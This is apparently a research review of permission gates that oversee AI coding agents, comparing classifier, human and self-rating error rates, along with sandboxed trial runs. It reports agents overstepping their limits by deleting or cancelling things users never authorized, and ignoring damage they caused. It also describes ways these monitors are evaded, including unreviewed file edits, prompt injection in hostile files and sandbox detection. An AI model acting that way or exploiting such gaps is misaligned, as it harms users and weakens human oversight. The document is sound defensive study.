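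For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which objects the user had authorized, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. An action that touched anything else counted as unsafe. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Let through | 115 | 89 | 204 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

The miss rate was 81.0 percent (115 of 142; 95 percent interval 73.8 to 87.4 percent), and the false-alarm rate was 19.8 percent.

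Some unsafe changes got through because the classifier never reviewed them. The agent made 93 of the changes (36.8 percent) by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of these edits were unsafe. Of the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3 percent) and stopped 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9 percent).

Ji and colleagues don't report how well the gate's decisions agreed with the labels beyond chance, but their table has the data needed to calculate it. The gate's decision matched the label for 116 of the 253 actions, or 45.8 percent, compared with 46.2 percent expected by chance. Kappa is therefore −0.01, or −0.02 for the actions the classifier reviewed, so a block on these prompts was no evidence that an action was unsafe.

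The gate had some skill on job cancellations, which the pooled figure doesn't show. It stopped 15 of 32 unsafe cancellations and only 6 of 57 safe ones, a kappa of 0.39. For service restarts, it stopped 1 of 4 unsafe actions and 13 of 40 safe ones. The classifier seems to have reacted partly to how serious a command looked. When the prompts involved high-impact systems instead of low-impact ones, false alarms rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent, while misses fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 percent.

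Two features of the test affect how far these numbers apply elsewhere. First, a file inside the project represented the cloud storage, so the agent could "delete" stored objects by editing a list. This accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in that task. In most real projects, editing a local file doesn't delete anything in the cloud, although projects that keep live settings in files have this weakness. Second, a model decided which actions were unsafe. One person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44.

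### Why the miss rate was 17 percent in one test and 70 in another

The 17 percent miss rate is for the classifier's two stages, so it is most comparable to the 70.3 percent for reviewed actions. Both figures can be right because each is an average over the dangerous actions its testers collected, and those can differ between tests.

Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work and were alarming enough for an employee to notice. In the stress test, the right and wrong targets are next to each other and look nearly alike. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel the job for ticket 4812, and the agent also cancels one for ticket 4819. Sometimes only a listing of the jobs would show who owns the second job, and the classifier never receives that listing.

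False alarm rates differ for the same reason. Most harmless actions in ordinary traffic, such as running tests, look nothing like dangerous ones, but the harmless actions in the stress test were deletions and restarts, like the dangerous ones. Similarly, in the triage results, GPT-5-mini easily told the most urgent children from the least urgent but struggled to distinguish neighboring urgency levels.

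Vague requests also increase the number of dangerous actions a gate has to catch. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, ran 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks without a gate. Among runs in which agents acted, they changed something they shouldn't have in 9.6 percent when the prompt named the exact target, and in 75.1 percent when it used a phrase like "the old one". Agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). The study used small or inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger agents may guess less.

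A company whose employees mostly write code in their own projects should expect results closer to Anthropic's figure, while one that asks agents to clean up shared systems should expect results closer to the stress test's. Since April, Claude Sonnet 5 has become auto mode's default classifier, and new rules cover cluster commands that affect other users' jobs. These changes might lower the 70.3 percent, but edits inside the project still skip review unless they touch protected files.

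### People reviewing the same commands

Anthropic published a comparison between the classifier and human reviewers in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not that it was about this prompt. Nothing harmful ran if they approved the command.

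The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

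People caught only 6 of the classifier's 116 misses. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring both to approve would have caught 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a person would have to review about 175,000 actions for each additional catch. The classifier would have caught 800 of the 910 commands that people approved.

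Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, found the comparison convincing but pointed out that 11 percent of the commands still got through. He also asked for more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a small third-party program that secretly steals data, using a command that wouldn't look wrong to a classifier or a person.

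### How far the tester study applies

Because the planted commands didn't arise from the testers' work, a classifier that compares each action with the user's request should catch them more easily than overeager actions that almost fit the task. But the 89 percent is close to the 83 percent of Anthropic's 52 real cases that auto mode caught.

The testers also had little to lose, and people whose own databases were at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study, and the study reports no false-alarm rate for either reviewer. These limitations are reasons to doubt the exact 13.6 percent, but their effects would have to be very large to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

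Reviewers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. They might therefore do better if prompted only twice a day, but even the early rate is low.

In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous. It looks worse beside the tester study and another Anthropic figure, that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently read and object when asked about the direction of their own project. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, so the 39 percent doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

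Many users had also stopped reviewing commands one by one. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where almost nothing needs approval. Without a classifier, these users' commands would often run unreviewed.

### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to share it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

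This comparison avoids planted commands, but users at that time had to opt in to auto mode, so those who did may have worked on different projects from those who didn't. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily, for instance because of attempts the classifier had blocked, those extra harmless sessions would lower auto mode's figure. The result agrees with the tester study but is weaker evidence than its real-world setting suggests.

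To test the classifier against attackers, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then reduced the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent by giving the same classifier more context. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

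In a separate evaluation of prompt injection, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time when the same models ran without the gate, so the test barely measures what the gate adds. The effect of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when the model had full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 percent. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

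### Reviewers at OpenAI and Cursor

Other companies have built separate reviewers, but have published less about their misses. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of the actions that needed approval in its Codex traffic. Dangerous actions were too rare in that traffic to measure safety, so OpenAI used partly synthetic cases. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) reports that the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of the cases of overeager behavior. Its miss rate of about 10 percent is lower than Anthropic's 17 percent, but different companies built the two test sets, and the confidence intervals would probably overlap.

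Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, also calls its reviewer Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this classifier can open files before it decides. This matters for a command such as "python script.py", whose effects depend on what the script contains. Claude Code's classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the text is in a tool call, but it can't read one that existed before the session. The drawback of Cursor's design is that text in a hostile file could influence the reviewer directly.

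Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labeled actions from about 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions, plus synthetic examples of dangerous actions. They also ran cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that the policy was unclear and rewrote it. This check needs no reference labels, but it can't detect cases where the classifier is consistently wrong.

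In use, Cursor's classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had roughly 40 percent of actions blocked. These figures show that the classifier rarely interrupts people, but not how well it identifies risky actions, because blocking a random 4 percent of actions would interrupt people just as rarely. Cursor has not published a miss rate.

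### The comparison nobody has made

No study here compares a self-rating agent with a separate classifier on the same actions. The closest experiment, by Khullar and colleagues, found that a model rated an action more leniently in the conversation where it had taken the action than in a new one. This isolates the effect of where the rating takes place, but a deployed classifier also differs from the agent in its instructions, its information and often its underlying model. The researchers also excluded runs in which the model denied having taken a harmful action or substituted a safer one. The model may have been most alert to the danger in those runs, so excluding them could make self-rating look worse than it is.

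Anthropic's test of what to show the classifier also provides indirect evidence. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which suggests that the agent's account of its own work can mislead a rater. But Anthropic added both at once, so the tool results may have caused the decline, and it never asked the agent for a rating.

A direct test would record the agent's rating just before each action reaches the classifier, then pair the two judgments on each action and count the errors, as in the tester study. The most important count is how many of the classifier's misses the agent would catch. It might catch more than the testers did, because it has read the listing that shows who owns each job or branch. It might catch almost none if it proposed the action because it had misread that listing or treated a vague request as consent.

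## Showing the rater what an action will do

Even a rater with good judgement can't rate an action correctly without knowing the fact that makes it dangerous. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". The make tool reads its instructions from a file called a Makefile, which differs from project to project. Depending on the project, "clean" might delete a folder of temporary files that the next build will recreate, or it might delete the source code and the git history.

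*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same request and command carry different risks in two projects. A rater that sees only the request and the command has to give both projects the same rating, so it will get one of them wrong.

Triage nurses face a similar problem before they take a patient's vital signs. In *Effect of vital signs on triage decisions* (Cooper, Schriger and colleagues, 2002), 625 nurses rated the urgency of 14,285 patients before and after learning their vital signs. The nurses moved 5.5 percent of patients to a more urgent level and 2.4 percent to a less urgent one, and the later ratings better predicted whether patients were sent home or admitted to hospital. Nurses changed 11.2 percent of ratings when they had trouble communicating with the patient, compared with 7.7 percent otherwise.

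But raters can still disagree when they have the same facts. In *Interobserver agreement in emergency department triage* (2003), pairs of nurses who rated the same 201 patients agreed with a kappa of 0.30 before they knew the vital signs and 0.25 afterwards.

### Running the command before deciding

Wu and colleagues built CAPER, a gate that runs each shell command in isolation and judges what it did. It works in five steps:

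1. The agent works in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. Before each command, CAPER saves a snapshot of the container.
2. CAPER runs the command with the network switched off, while a tracing program records what it does. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. CAPER condenses the record into a short report of file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
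4. A separate model, the approver, reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow the command.
5. If the approver allows it, CAPER keeps the result and gives the agent the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, an agent ran a project script that was supposed to check the project's dependencies. The approver blocked the script because the report showed that it had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside servers. Nothing in the request or the command suggested that the script would do this.

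CAPER keeps the result of the trial run, so an allowed command runs only once. The snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver typically takes another three seconds, about as long as it takes without a report.

### Dangerous tasks with harmless twins

To test whether the report helps, Wu and colleagues needed tasks in which the command didn't show the danger. They started with 13 small projects from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). In each task, a user asks the agent to do a routine job, such as deploying the project, by running a particular tool. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues made 102 dangerous tasks by putting the harmful step in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

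Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, but its tool does only what was requested. As with AgentAbstain's paired tasks, a gate can't do well by always blocking or always allowing. A program labels the tasks by checking whether the protected file survived. Two models could tell the twins apart when they saw each tool's complete code and all the changes it had made, and they got all 1,224 judgements right.

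The main comparison kept the agent and the approver the same and changed only the approver's information:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | (none) |
| The conversation, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

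With the conversation alone, the approver prevented much of the harm, but mostly because it blocked many actions in general, including 63 of the 102 harmless twins. Showing it the observed effects reduced harm further and cut the number of blocked twins to one. A test without the twins would have ranked prediction first and would not have revealed its high false-alarm rate.

Showing predicted effects led to four fewer harmful outcomes than showing observed effects, a difference that could be due to chance, but it also blocked 62 more twins. Even if the difference in harm is real, and half of all tasks were dangerous, prediction would be the better choice only if a harmful outcome were more than about 15 times as bad as a false block. If one task in 1,000 were dangerous, it would have to be about 15,000 times as bad.

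Wu and colleagues also compared CAPER with auto mode inside Claude Code, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judging model for both. Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It blocked the harmful command in 4 of the 102 dangerous tasks and the matching command in 4 of the twins, so its blocks didn't distinguish the two groups. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of dangerous tasks with auto mode and 6.9 percent with CAPER. The auto mode figure may not apply to the commercial product, which uses a Claude model as its classifier.

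The advantage was smaller on SABER, a benchmark of 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to do the job often causes harm. Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER lowered the share of tasks that ended in harm from 14.8 to 10.0 percent, but CAPER also blocked 25 percent of all commands, compared with auto mode's 10 percent. SABER has no matched harmless cases, so it is unknown how many of the extra blocks were false alarms.

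### Why predictions make a rater cautious but not selective

For the prediction test, a model read the command and the files it referred to, then predicted what would happen. The approver's false alarms depended on how the tool was packaged:

| What the approver saw | Script | Makefile | Chain of scripts | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 100% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| The conversation | 65% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
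| The conversation and predicted effects | 46% | 58% | 46% | 100% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

*Share of harmless twins blocked*

When the approver saw only the command, it judged by how the command looked. It blocked every "./run.sh" and "./tool" but hardly ever blocked "make go", although all of these commands were harmless in the twins. Predictions didn't help with compiled programs, which the predicting model couldn't read, and the approver blocked every twin that used one.

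The approver still blocked about half of the twins whose code the predicting model could read. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that remains after a prediction. A prediction that includes possible damage gives the approver a reason to block the command, but one that includes none gives it little reason to allow the command, because the model may have overlooked something. A record of what the command changed can justify either decision.

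When the record left out the changed lines, harm rose from 7.8 to 13.7 percent, entirely because of tasks in which the tool overwrote a file. A list of changes makes a deletion obvious, but an overwritten file looks like any other edited file unless the record shows that its contents are gone.

Better information also doesn't replace good judgement. Giving a weaker approver a report of an action's observed effects cut the share of twins it blocked from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm did not fall (25.5 percent without the report and 33.3 percent with it).

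Oddly, the approver did best when it saw the observed effects and the command but not the conversation. Only 1.0 percent of dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked no twins. The conversation may have made some of the damage look like part of the job. The test also favors ignoring the conversation, because destroying the protected file is always wrong in the test. In real work, the approver needs the conversation because the user may have asked for that deletion.

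### Evidence for and against prediction

Prediction has done better in other tests. *SafePred* (2026) describes a gate that predicts the consequences of a computer-use agent's actions. On one set of short-term risks, the gate raised compliance with safety policies from 82.1 to 98.2 percent and task success from 21.4 to 42.9 percent.

However, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found that such gains don't necessarily come from the content of the predictions. In their test on office-style workflows, a gate based on predictions raised one model's safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When they kept the gate's decisions but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while the task-completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, so that the gate blocked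 what it would have allowed, task completion fell to 13.7 and safety reached 90.1, because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules.

In the same test, Zhao and colleagues also ran each action in a sandbox and gave the agent the real result, but this worked no better than predictions, with a safety score of 84.7. This test and CAPER involve different dangers, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues' workflows mainly test whether an agent stays within its permissions for tools and data, and a rater can often judge that from the proposed action. Wu and colleagues hid the danger inside the tool. Running an action first is therefore most useful when its effects depend on something the rater can't see.

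### When the agent reviews its own changes

An agent could also check the effects of its actions itself and undo any damage. YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, allows this by keeping an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. After each command, the agent sees a summary of what changed and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user decides whether to keep the changes.

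In Zhong and colleagues' own test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes but considered them part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment.

Wu and colleagues tried the same approach on their 102 dangerous tasks with another model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The agent undid changes in 66 of them, but 35.3 percent of the tasks still ended in harm:

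| | Ended in harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent undid something | 3 | 63 | 66 |
| Agent undid nothing | 33 | 3 | 36 |
| Total | 36 | 66 | 102 |

When the agent tried to undo its changes, it nearly always succeeded. Most of the harm came from runs where the agent saw the list of changes and left them in place. Undoing also often left the job unfinished. The agent safely completed only 22.5 percent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 60.8 percent under CAPER, which explains each action it blocks so the agent can try another way.

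Wu and colleagues conclude that the judgement should come from outside the agent and before the change takes effect. Their results support the combination but can't show how much each part contributes. The approver was a different model from the agent and had detailed instructions on what to look for. A fairer test of self-rating would give the agent the same report and instructions before CAPER keeps the result. The 35.3 percent also counts damage still awaiting the user's review, so a careful user could have rejected some of it.

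Reports from real use suggest that agents often fail to notice damage when they have no summary of what an action will do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of the cases where its reaction was known. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so this figure doesn't apply to all mistakes.

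### Effects that a trial run can't show

CAPER can only undo changes inside its container. Restoring the snapshot doesn't reverse an email or a payment that has already been sent, so CAPER switches the network off. The approver then learns that a command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done. In the branch example, the trial deletion would fail to connect, and the report would contain nothing about the three branches with unfinished work.

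Some systems hold outgoing actions back instead. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tries out local changes and keeps messages and requests in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes another that holds back network requests, but it uses fixed rules to judge what a command did. Ways to reverse an action after its release are rare, even in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back a bad decision, and even fewer could undo an outside effect such as a payment.

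CAPER also covers only shell commands and observes each one once. A program might behave differently on another day, detect that it is in a sandbox, or set up harm that happens later. An attacker could also spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER in these ways.

Finally, a trial run can't establish what the user allowed. If a developer rehearsed the branch deletion on a copy of the shared server, the report would list forty deleted branches, three of them with work that exists nowhere else. The approver would know what would be lost, but would still have to decide whether the user's instruction to "clean up old branches" allowed it.

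## Deciding when an agent's own rating may let it proceed

Some coding agents, including OpenHands and Cline, already use their own risk labels to decide whether to ask the user before acting. Neither product's documentation gives error rates for those labels, so developers who want to use self-ratings must run their own tests to decide how far to trust them.

### Products that act on the agent's own label

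OpenHands gets the rating in the same reply as the action, so it needs no second model call. According to OpenHands' *Security*, the software adds a required "security_risk" field to every tool that can change something, and the model fills it in when it writes the tool call. The software then passes the rating to the confirmation policy, which compares it with a threshold.

| Label | Documented examples | Default policy |
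|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading files, listing folders, searching | Runs |
| Medium | Editing or creating files, sending requests to other software (API calls) | Runs |
| High | Deleting files, system commands, gaining extra privileges | Waits for the user |
| Unknown | Complex commands, ambiguous operations | Waits for the user |

These definitions can produce errors even if the model follows them exactly. Deleting a scratch file is rated "high", so the user gets a needless question. Paying a supplier through a bank's API could be rated "medium", so the payment would go through without the user being asked. Developers can write their own definitions, and a sample in the documentation rates all network access as high.

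OpenHands' documentation contradicts itself about whether the agent rates its own actions. One line in the security guide says a separate language model does the rating, but the architecture page describes the rating as part of the agent's own reply. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, also describes OpenHands' agent as rating its own actions.

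Cline, another coding agent, has no fixed list of safe commands. According to Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode*, the model marks each command as safe or as requiring approval, and users can let those it marks safe run automatically. The model commonly treats running tests as safe and asks before installing a package, but the documentation calls these "examples, not guarantees". Cline recommends leaving automatic commands off until the user has a specific reason to turn them on.

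In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.classifier* describes a separate inner agent that decides whether a tool call needs human approval. By default, the inner agent uses the same model as the agent it checks, so the two may share blind spots.

### The case against letting a self-rating decide

Some security specialists don't want safety to depend on any model's judgement. Willison (2026) agrees with security researcher Johann Rehberger that an agent that might attract an attacker can only be run safely in a sandbox. They also recommend restricting its network access, monitoring it, and keeping passwords and keys out of its reach.

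Willison was commenting on an incident in which auto mode's classifier let a malware process start. Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the process, but the classifier blocked that command. The agent's judgement was better than the classifier's at that point, so the incident doesn't support preferring classifiers to self-ratings. But self-ratings have an extra weakness under attack, because the text that persuades an agent to run a harmful command is still in the conversation when the agent rates that command.

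A sandbox doesn't settle every case, because some tasks, such as emailing a customer or deleting a branch on a shared server, require access to the outside world. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that a written policy should determine which actions need explicit approval. A model can misjudge what is sensitive, and an attacker can persuade it that a risky action is routine. Where to draw the line is also often a legal or business decision. They would enforce the policy in the software that carries out tool calls, where nothing in the agent's conversation can switch it off.

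One argument for self-rating is that it costs almost nothing. Brennan (2025), in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, a post on OpenHands' blog, warns that separate analyzers can double an agent's cost and slow down every step. A gate can reduce that added cost by sending only some actions to a separate model. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of Codex use, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. If reviewing every action doubled the cost, reviewing only those 720 would add about 7 percent. Fixed rules are cheaper still because they need no model call.

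Supporters can also argue that the agent has the most information about its situation, since it may be the only one that has read the list of branches and seen who last changed them. But a label of "low" leaves that information out, so nobody can check it. The agent can instead report the facts behind its rating, for example that the main branch already contains everything in these forty branches. The gate can then confirm this with a git command before it allows the deletion.

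### Letting the rating raise the level but not lower it

Under a raise-only rule, the final risk level is the highest of the levels from the fixed rules, any separate check and the agent. The agent's rating can therefore make a check stricter but can't remove one, even if the agent wrongly rates an action "low". This lets the agent flag dangers that the rules don't cover. For example, a rule might allow the agent to empty a temporary folder, but the agent could rate that action "high" if it had read that the folder holds the only copy of a report.

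Several products combine their checks in this way:

- OpenHands warns that the model doing the rating "can be manipulated". It offers fixed rules that developers can combine with the self-rating, and the highest level wins.
- IBM's coding agent, Bob, asks for manual confirmation of commands with high-risk patterns even if the user has put them on the allowed list, according to IBM's *auto approving actions*.
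- Hermes, one of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, blocks twelve patterns, such as wiping a disk, even when the user has turned approvals off. It reads that setting only at startup, so hostile instructions can't change it during a session.

The rule gives little protection if the fixed rules rate unrecognized actions as low risk. A sample analyzer in the OpenHands guide looks for a few patterns, such as "sudo", and returns "low" for everything else. The agent's own rating is then the only safeguard against dangerous commands that match none of the patterns. Unrecognized actions should start at a level that requires a check, as they do in Waghmare and Sufi's registry of tools.

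An "unknown" rating can create another gap. When OpenHands combines several ratings, it normally ignores "unknown" if any other rating is a definite level. So if an agent rates its own action "low" and the only other analyzer returns "unknown", the action runs, although "unknown" alone would have prompted the user. Developers can close this gap with the "propagate_unknown" setting.

A raise-only rule can also cause more false alarms, because the agent can add stops but never remove any. A separate check can reduce these false alarms if it can dismiss the agent's warning and return the action to the risk level set by the rules.

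### When mistakes are cheap to undo

An agent's rating of its own risk is easier to accept when a mistake would do little harm. Partnership on AI recommends stronger failure detection where stakes are high or actions are hard to reverse. Its recommendation doesn't cover self-ratings, but the same reasoning supports lighter checks for low-stakes work in a test environment. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) suggests relaxing confirmation for safe, read-only operations such as searching text with grep.

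The cost formula supports this position because its threshold for stopping an action is high when a mistake takes only a minute or two to undo. Even a mediocre self-rating may be good enough to decide whether such an action should proceed.

However, the agent shouldn't decide which actions are reversible, because the same misunderstanding could lead it to call an irreversible deletion both reversible and safe. A rule should decide instead, and it should check the facts it relies on. For instance, Cline saves checkpoints that let users roll back its edits, so a rule could confirm that a checkpoint exists before letting the agent's rating determine whether an edit proceeds. Reading private data also needs limits.

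### Comparing the rating with the real alternative

Another view is that a self-rating should decide wherever it does better than whatever would replace it. If it catches more dangerous actions than a tired reviewer would, replacing it with that reviewer makes the system less safe. The main argument comes from Brennan, who writes that engineers will "blindly hit" yes when an agent asks for permission, and often choose "don't ask again" to save time. He regards confirmation prompts as a stopgap that adds little security. Anthropic used a similar argument about approval fatigue to justify auto mode. Neither proposes relying on a self-rating alone, and Brennan also recommends sandboxes and fixed policies.

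An agent's own rating may easily catch more dangerous actions than a human reviewer does. People stopped only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, so a self-rating that missed half of them would still catch more than three times as many. This comparison is valid only if the agent rates actions it has just produced, because tests on actions from other sources can hide self-attribution bias. The comparison also has to include false alarms.

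Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so a team that can use such a classifier should compare the self-rating with it rather than with a tired person, who is often no longer the alternative. Someone who would otherwise run the agent without any checks could benefit from a fairly inaccurate self-rating, unless it makes them confident enough to give the agent access to more systems.

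### Stopping with a reason

A label of "high" stops an action but doesn't tell the user what would make it safe. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose informed abstention, in which the agent pauses before its next tool call, names what is missing and suggests how to get it. They describe three situations:

| What is missing | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The user writes "give Sarah a bonus" without an amount or a surname | Ask for those details |
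| Confirmation of the facts | The agent can't tell whether its last change worked | Run one limited check, then hand over to a person if the answer is still unclear |
| Authorization | The next step would make a major change that the user hasn't approved | State the exact action and its consequences, then ask |

They tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in human resources and computer infrastructure. In 120 of these, something was missing and the agent should have stopped. The other 24 supplied the missing item, so the agent should have gone ahead. Each model worked without a policy on when to stop, then with a policy in its prompt, and then with checks in the software around its tools. These checks included a separate model, GPT-4o, that judged whether the user had authorized the action. The table shows four of the seven models:

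| Model | Hazardous tasks blocked (no policy / prompt / software checks) | Authorized tasks completed (no policy / prompt / software checks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 63% / 88% | 92% / 83% / 75% |

The prompt condition is the closest to self-triage because the agent itself decides whether to stop. Its effect depended heavily on the model. It led GPT-4o to complete only 1 of the 24 authorized tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more of them and also blocked slightly more of the hazardous ones. Bonagiri and colleagues also found that a strict instruction to quit when unsure affected some models far more than others.

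The software checks gave all seven models their highest blocking rates, between 87.5 and 90.8 percent. But the test favors these checks, because the tasks contain the kinds of gaps that the checks look for. Some of the remaining failures may have been harmless, though. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say the rates stopped at about 90 percent because in some tasks the agent refused without calling a tool, so the checks never ran.

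### Combining fixed risk with the model's doubt

A gate can also use a model's uncertainty about its own judgement. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025) propose giving each tool a fixed risk score that reflects its importance to the company. When an agent requests access for a new task, a separate model works out which tools the task needs and estimates its own uncertainty from 0 to 1. A person reviews the request if either number is above its threshold.

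In their example, the thresholds are 8 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. An agent responding to an attack proposes to change a firewall (risk 9.5) and restore a database (risk 7). The task takes the higher of the two risk scores and has an uncertainty of 0.75, so it goes to a person. Another agent proposes to count new sales leads and post the total in a chat channel. That task has a risk of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so the agent can proceed.

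This is a form of the raise-only rule, since confidence can't cancel a high risk score. But uncertainty adds little protection if the model is usually overconfident, as coding agents were when they estimated their chances of success. Fleming and colleagues suggest running the model several times, or asking several models, and measuring how much the answers differ. This can reveal unstable judgements but not mistakes the models make consistently. Fleming and colleagues report no tests of the proposal.

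Training could also reduce the pressure to finish a task, which might otherwise lead an agent to underrate a risk. Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control and will guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

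An agent that followed this ranking would have less reason to label a risky step "low" to get the job done. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, so its effect on ratings is unknown. The ranking also wouldn't prevent honest mistakes, such as an agent wrongly believing that it owns a branch.

### A procedure for granting and withdrawing permission

A developer can combine these ideas without assuming that the agent's ratings are accurate:

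1. Set a minimum level by rule for each kind of action: run, separate check or ask a person. Anything the rules don't cover gets a separate check. A model can draft the rules, but people should review them, because Ji and colleagues warn that a wrong label can let a dangerous action through.
2. Let the agent's rating raise that level but never lower it.
3. Send disagreements to a separate check. If the rule allows an action but the agent rates it "high", a separate classifier decides whether to allow it, block it or ask a person.
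4. Have people audit a sample of the actions that went through, including those that nobody flagged.
5. Withdraw the permission if the miss rate exceeds a limit set in advance. The minimum for that kind of action then rises from "run" to "separate check".

| Minimum set by rule | Agent rates the action low | Agent rates the action high |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Runs, and may enter the audit | Separate check |
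| Separate check | Separate check | Separate check, with the agent's reason |
| Ask a person | Person decides | Person decides, with the agent's reason |

The agent's "low" rating has an effect only in the first row, where a developer has already allowed this kind of action to run unless the agent flags it. Developers should allow this only for actions that are easy to undo, or where tests show that the self-rating works better than what would otherwise be used.

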